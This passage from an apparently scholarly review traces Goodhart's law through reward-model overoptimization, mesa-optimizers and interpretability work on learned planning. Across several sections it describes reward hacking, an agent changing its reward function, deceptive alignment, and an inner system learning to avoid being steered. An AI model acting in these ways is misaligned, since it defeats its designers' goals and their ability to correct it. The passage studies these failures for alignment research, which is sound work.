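Much of the experimental work on overoptimization since 2019 compares ways of pursuing a flawed reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. This seems at first to be a comparison of selection with control, since only reinforcement learning changes the model. They found that the true score was about d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that differ between the methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns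 to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, so its decline is more drawn out.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They interpreted the curves using the four Goodhart types. Bell-shaped noise that is independent of the goal can't explain the eventual decline in the true score. They attributed this decline, and so most of β, to extremal failure, because the models produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. β shrank as reward models grew. They saw regressional failure in the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and true scores. They expected no adversarial failure because the models of 2022 were not capable enough for it.

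Their example of causal failure can be used to test Manheim's mapping. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length. Best-of-n can only pick from answers the model already writes, and many of the long ones will be informative. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to pad its answers, which is closer to an intervention. If the mapping applied here, reinforcement learning should give worse answers at the same proxy score. It did at first, but later reached a higher peak true score than best-of-n. The experiment did not isolate length, so this is only weak evidence against the mapping.

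Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model during optimization. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the distance d into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final true score, or about 2.3βd for ten stages. The losses they had linked to regressional failure would stay the same. So checking against the goal along the way, as the gambler does, should help with extremal failure in particular.

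*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes tests in environments where each move affects the next. The researchers generated small grid worlds, random decision problems and branching trees, each with a true reward and proxies at varying distances from it. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. Failures were milder for agents that gave future rewards little weight.

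The researchers explain the fall geometrically. They represent each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction of movement. Suppose the goal increases in the direction (1, 0) and the proxy in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Moving in the proxy's direction raises both until the policy reaches a face. The policy must then move along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is (−0.6, 0.8), each unit of movement raises the proxy by 0.28 and lowers the goal by 0.6. The goal falls because the agent has run out of ways to improve the proxy that also help the goal, not because it has damaged anything. This is closest to an extremal failure.

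These experiments mostly tested selection, so they are weak tests of what Manheim wrote about control. Demski remarked in *Selection vs Control* that people often use reinforcement learning offline, to produce a good agent. Gao and colleagues' models answered a prompt, received a score and moved on to another prompt, and no answer changed the world or the reward model. The agents in the small environments did act in sequence, but the researchers found their policies by value iteration, which calculates good policies from a complete description of the environment. No agent had to act on the bad policies considered along the way.

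Theory also suggests that the gap between the two methods is small in this setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence as n grows. Aouad and colleagues modelled reward optimization as picking from a list of independent, normally distributed values using noisy comparisons. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so an optimizer can do no better than the best of 2M random draws. For large M, that is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The model fits their data, which is good evidence that such experiments involve selection. They left training an actual policy to future work.

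Extremal failure can still be severe for a controller that plans. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the best expected outcome according to a fixed proxy. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A robot with an untrained network would probably fall over, while a superintelligent one given an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to satisfy it. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

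This result counts against Manheim's suggestion that extremal failures are less worrying in control. It also supports part of Demski's objection, since the damage comes from the agent's search over policies. But the agent carries out its chosen policy in the real environment, so its mistake has the same kind of consequences as a controller's.

### When predictions change what they predict

Research on performative prediction, in which a forecast affects what it forecasts, comes closer to testing the causal half of the mapping. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys the field. Developers fit a model to existing data and release it, people respond, and the data change. The best model for the old data is then usually not the best for the new data. The survey treats some of these cases as examples of Goodhart's law but warns against reducing the whole field to it.

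Suppose a route planner forecasts that a road will take f minutes, and lower forecasts attract more drivers, so the trip actually takes 50 − f/2 minutes. A forecast of 20 leads to a 40-minute trip. If the developers retrain the planner on that result and it forecasts 40, fewer drivers take the road and the trip takes 30. With further retraining, the forecast and the trip time converge at about 33 minutes. If drivers react more strongly, so that the trip takes 80 − 1.5f minutes, retraining produces forecasts of 20, 50 and 5, and the swings keep growing. Like Manheim's oracle, the planner only answers questions, but it changes the traffic because drivers rely on its forecasts.

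In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can generalize when its predictions affect the people in its data, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the people in the data behave as predicted while the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on its data but fails on the population. They found a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, which is close to Manheim's premise about controllers. They also found that retraining on data the model has already distorted can improve the guarantees on how well it generalizes, so a controller that can't reset its environment may still learn from the changes it has caused.

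## The fourth post: optimizers produced by training

In his last post, from 12 August 2019, Manheim considered what happens when a selection process produces a system that goes on optimizing. He argued that mesa-optimizers are control systems built within selection systems. A base optimizer usually tests candidates in simulation, using few resources, then outputs one that acts in the world. Manheim wrote that the idea was not yet completely clear to him and that he hoped to replace the post with a link once someone had explained it better.

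Such a system can fail at two levels. The base optimizer can produce a mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal, and the mesa-optimizer can fail at its own goal. The maze agent that heads for red furniture instead of a blue door fails only at the first level, because it reaches what it pursues. An agent that pursues doors but gets stuck in a dead end fails only at the second level.

One of Manheim's examples is a chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, does this. The network gives each legal move a prior probability and predicts the result from each position the search reaches. The search visits a move more often if it has a higher prior or better predicted results,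 and the engine plays the most visited move. Manheim calls the tree search direct optimization because it only follows the rules of chess and leaves evaluation to the network. So if the program is misaligned, the fault lies almost entirely in the selection of the network, unless someone coded the rules wrongly.

The label doesn't fit Manheim's earlier account, in which direct solution involves no search. He admitted that tree search looks like selection in some respects. His other example, the rocket's guidance system, fits better. It cannot revise the parameters its designers chose if conditions change, so Manheim expected such a regime change to be especially damaging.

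Self-driving cars can combine both levels in a loop. Each car steers using a shared trained network, which the company later updates with the cars' data and sends back to them. A car can still crash between updates, but Manheim thought the updates would plausibly reduce misalignment.

### Superoptimizers, suboptimizers and transoptimizers

Manheim compares a base optimizer and the optimizer it produces to a principal and an agent, such as an employer and an employee. Sometimes the agent fails because it shares the principal's mistaken model. A commenter doubted that this was misalignment, arguing that a program that takes a reasoning test and makes the same mistakes as its programmer has solved the problems just as the programmer would.

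Manheim distinguishes three cases where the models or goals differ, though he was even less sure of this part. A mesa-superoptimizer finds clever ways around the base optimizer's less intelligent model. Suppose training limits a trading program's risk with a check that treats all companies' shares as independent. The program learns from past prices that two companies' shares move together and buys both. If each holding typically gains or loses $20,000 a day, the check calculates a combined figure of about $28,000, but the actual figure is $40,000. The program can take more risk than its designers intended and still pass.

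A mesa-suboptimizer uses a simpler model than the base optimizer and fails in a way the base optimizer could have avoided. Suppose a drone's controller is trained in a simulator that models how air thins with altitude, but all the training flights are near sea level. The controller may then treat air density as constant. At 3,000 metres the air is about a quarter less dense, so the usual rotor speed gives about a quarter less lift and the drone sinks.

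A mesa-transoptimizer differs from the base optimizer in its goals, as an employee may differ from an employer, or in its model of the world. The maze agent that pursues red things is an example. One commenter suggested calling problems caused by different models "terminology issues". Someone replied with the example of a base optimizer that uses a thermometer on the wall and a mesa-optimizer that uses one on the floor. Both try to set "the temperature", but they mean different things by it. The person replying concluded that agents with different models can communicate reliably only through claims about particular facts. An AI system would then need either to model the world as people do or to receive its goals and constraints in such concrete terms.

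The first and third cases bring back the adversarial failures that Manheim had left out of his third post, because a system with its own goal that exploits gaps in its training is an agent exploiting a proxy. Manheim thought the third case might resemble failures among several agents more than the usual story of a runaway superintelligence. But the thermometers and the drone involve no conflict of purpose, and the drone's failure is ordinary model insufficiency.

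The three cases also assume that the base optimizer has a model of the system it is adjusting, which that system can get around or fall short of. A team of engineers has such a model, but gradient descent does not, so its "model" can only mean the training environment and the scoring rule.

Manheim ended by noting that a controller is often part of the world it acts on, so its model must be smaller than that world. Similarly, a base optimizer would need to be "larger" than its mesa-optimizer to predict the mesa-optimizer's behaviour. The base optimizer could then safely build only suboptimizers, and Manheim doubted that anyone could guarantee this in general. A commenter thought equal size might be less of an obstacle if an agent understood itself and built a mesa-optimizer to the same design.

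Manheim planned to write next about embedded agents, which are part of the world they model. LessWrong's topic page for *Selection vs Control* lists his four posts and no fifth, so the series apparently ended with the fourth.

### Selectors in a controller's role

Manheim says that mesa-optimizers are always control systems, but Hubinger and colleagues define them by internal search, which is selection. One of Hubinger's co-authors offered a way to reconcile these views in the comments on *Selection vs Control*. In reinforcement learning, the learned algorithm is supposed to fill a controller's role whatever happens inside it, so it can use selection internally and still act as a controller, like Demski's chess program.

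This supports most of Manheim's claim, but not the word "always". Suppose a network searches internally for promising drug molecules, and chemists test its suggestions and discard the bad ones. The network is a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it is still part of a selection process. Manheim's directly optimizing guidance system presents the opposite problem, because it is clearly a controller but does not search.

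Demski thought such controllers deserved attention even though they don't search, because a safety technique that limited processing power to prevent internal search might not stop them. The co-author doubted that controllers without search could handle complex tasks. For example, a rocket that also had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures would probably need to search.

### Why training might produce an optimizer

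Manheim also argued that a mesa-optimizer whose actions have side effects will typically not share the base optimizer's goal. He reasoned that if the goals were the same, the base optimizer could run its own tests without giving up control. This assumes that the base optimizer decides whether to delegate, but gradient descent only adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score.

Even a manager with a perfectly loyal assistant might have reason to delegate, either for speed or to use local information. Once a rocket is in flight, for example, there is no time for engineers to run another simulation. Local information matters when, say, every training episode gives an agent ten slot machines with new odds, and the base optimizer updates the weights only after the episode. To win much money, the agent has to track the payouts as it plays.

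In a 2020 discussion of Demski's work, one participant generalized this argument. The base optimizer gets feedback on an action only after the agent has taken it, so any learning needed to choose the action must happen inside the agent. Another participant replied that one can update the weights after every observation, but still expected agents to learn to adapt internally. Delegation is therefore poor evidence that goals differ. The red-door example, where training rewards two goals equally, gives a better reason to expect a difference.

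Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, describes another arrangement, in which programmers write the inner learning and planning algorithm themselves and a base layer sends it rewards or other signals while it runs. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly this way, with the neocortex as the inner layer. One advantage is that the system can learn over a single long run. A base optimizer that had to score a whole lifetime before each adjustment, as evolution does, would be extremely slow.

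In Byrnes's scenario, the base layer is a controller, because nobody resets the inner layer between attempts. The inner layer can also learn to avoid being steered, like a person who refuses an addictive drug to keep its reward from changing their present goals. Manheim's picture of low-stakes trials followed by high-stakes control therefore covers only some of the ways to build such a system.

### Goodhart effects one level down

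Later in August 2019, the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kumar published *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, which connected the four Goodhart types to a different classification of safety problems. That classification compares what designers ideally want, the objective they state and the objective that the agent's behaviour reveals. Krakovna and Kumar attributed gaps between the ideal and stated objectives mainly to regressional and extremal failures, and gaps between the stated and revealed objectives mainly to causal ones.

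For example, a boat in a racing game circles to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Krakovna and Kumar count this as a regime change. An agent that breaks a vase because its reward ignores vases is a case of model insufficiency. An agent that should deliver diamonds in a game may change the reward function so that rocks count too, which is a causal failure.

They then treated the mesa-optimizer as a separate specification problem, in which the mesa-optimizer's objective is a proxy for the base optimizer's. They matched the four kinds of misalignment in Hubinger and colleagues' paper to the four Goodhart types. In approximate alignment, the two objectives agree up to some error, so the failure is regressional. In side-effect alignment, pursuing the mesa-optimizer's objective happens to serve the base objective in training, and the failure is extremal when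 it no longer does so outside training.

In instrumental alignment, the mesa-optimizer serves the base objective as a means to its own objective. A robot whose objective is to collect dust in its bag will clean the floor until it finds that it can vacuum soil out of a plant pot instead. This failure is causal, because the robot increases the proxy without serving the goal. Deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later, is adversarial.

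Krakovna and Kumar thought their mapping was consistent with Manheim's. Designers arrive at a stated objective by selection, while control produces the behaviour that reveals an agent's objective. But Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where regressional failures ended and extremal ones began, and they noted that an adversary could exploit a gap at almost any stage. Their four kinds of failure separate causes more cleanly than Manheim's three cases, which depend on whether one model is better than, simpler than or just different from another.

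### Whether search is required

Critics soon argued that the definition of a mesa-optimizer was too narrow because it might exclude humans, the standard example. Evolution produced humans, and they pursue goals of their own. But a person deciding what to do usually considers three or four options at most, and relies mostly on habits and rules of thumb. The brain also probably doesn't contain an explicit objective.

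A small network can likewise pursue the wrong thing without searching. Suppose training rewards an agent for opening chests with keys, and the network learns to follow the wall until it sees a key and then go to it. In a new maze with many keys and few chests, it may keep collecting keys it has no use for. The critics proposed worrying instead about "malign generalization", in which a system outside training competently does something worse than failing completely.

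When someone asked for a realistic case without a mesa-optimizer, the main proponent had none ready and offered humans as an example instead. A co-author of the original paper agreed that the term "optimization" assumed too much, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. The dispute affects safety methods because researchers might be able to find and read an explicit objective in a network, but may have nothing to extract if the network's goal is spread over many rules of thumb.

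Demski took up the question in 2020, after reports that some networks trained by reinforcement learning kept improving at a task after their weights were frozen. He pointed out that this improvement could happen without search. Shah compared it to a Pong player looking at the ball, since any good policy responds to what it observes. Demski agreed that the reports were weak evidence, but thinking about them still made him expect misaligned inner optimizers to be more common than he had before.

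He illustrated the difficulty with weather forecasts. If rain always lasts two days, a network that predicts rain after one rainy day has only learned a pattern. If the patterns keep changing, a good forecaster has to work out from recent days which one now applies. At some point a good model of the weather becomes a general learning algorithm, but there is no obvious boundary between the two. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argued that equally effective searchers and controllers are equally concerning because the consequences are the same.

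In 2022, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenged a main reason for expecting trained networks to use search at all. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training favours compact policies, and that a search procedure is compact because it can work out answers instead of storing them. The author replied that gradient descent works within a fixed computing budget and does not strongly favour short programs. If a network has, for example, 50 sequential steps to produce an answer, any steps it uses to compare options are unavailable for a better set of rules. The author accepted that training might still produce goal-directed control, and that search might help in tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes.

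John Wentworth objected that the author had defined search too narrowly, as evaluating many candidates. He defines it as any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution. People solve hard problems mostly by working on subproblems and analogies, so they count as searchers under his definition but hardly at all under the author's. The efficiency argument is much stronger against listing candidates than against general problem solving.

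The number of steps a network can search ahead can also grow exponentially with its depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it must turn back, in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With k layers, the transformer can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, so six layers give 9 steps and ten give 129. Gradient-based training can find this construction, but only from suitably chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning. The result shows that a network can learn to search within a fixed budget, but not that ordinary training favours search.

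### Planning inside trained networks

Researchers have since looked directly for planning inside networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in search procedure or model of the game, and learned from 250 million moves.

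The researchers trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent appeared to extend routes from both ends at once and abandon those that turned out not to work. When the researchers made it wait five turns before moving, its plans improved.

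To check that the plans caused the behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the agent's activity so that it represented the long route. Altering the last layer this way made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Particular channels store the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. Learned weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another path can replace it. Stronger paths also suppress conflicting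 ones.

When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the information these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level.

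This is good evidence of learned planning, and the planning is a form of selection because paths compete. It is weaker evidence for a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' full sense, because neither team found a separate, explicit objective that the network uses to score plans. Sokoban is also the kind of task for which *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* allowed an exception, since each level is new and rules of thumb often fail.

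In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network also looks ahead, even without its tree search. The network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. Manheim had attributed looking ahead to the tree search and judgement to the network, but the trained network does some of both.

Looking ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues read off, at each of the network's 15 layers, the move the network would have played if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the move at an earlier layer was the winning one, but the network's final move was different. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. In 97% of these puzzles, the network predicted better winning chances after the correct move than after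 the one it played.

The look-ahead worked normally in these positions. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. The training target would have put almost all its weight on the winning move, so it didn't cause the failures either. This weakens the co-author's argument that a selector will reliably choose something that scores well on its objective. A network can contain a working search and still have a habit that overrides it. Manheim's two levels don't separate the search from the habit, because he treats the mesa-optimizer as a single system with one goal.

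In language models, the evidence for planning is more limited. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

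They found less planning in rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when the researchers altered its representation of the rhyme, it switched to the new one about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so the model was carrying a rhyme forward without preparing for it. Earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did prepare, and *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication of the rhyme-planning result in open models.

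Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training may put little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to prepare for a word, the training text still supplies the correct preceding words, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this correction, so they expect it to create more pressure to plan. If they are right, a system trained in a controller's role is more likely to develop an internal selector.
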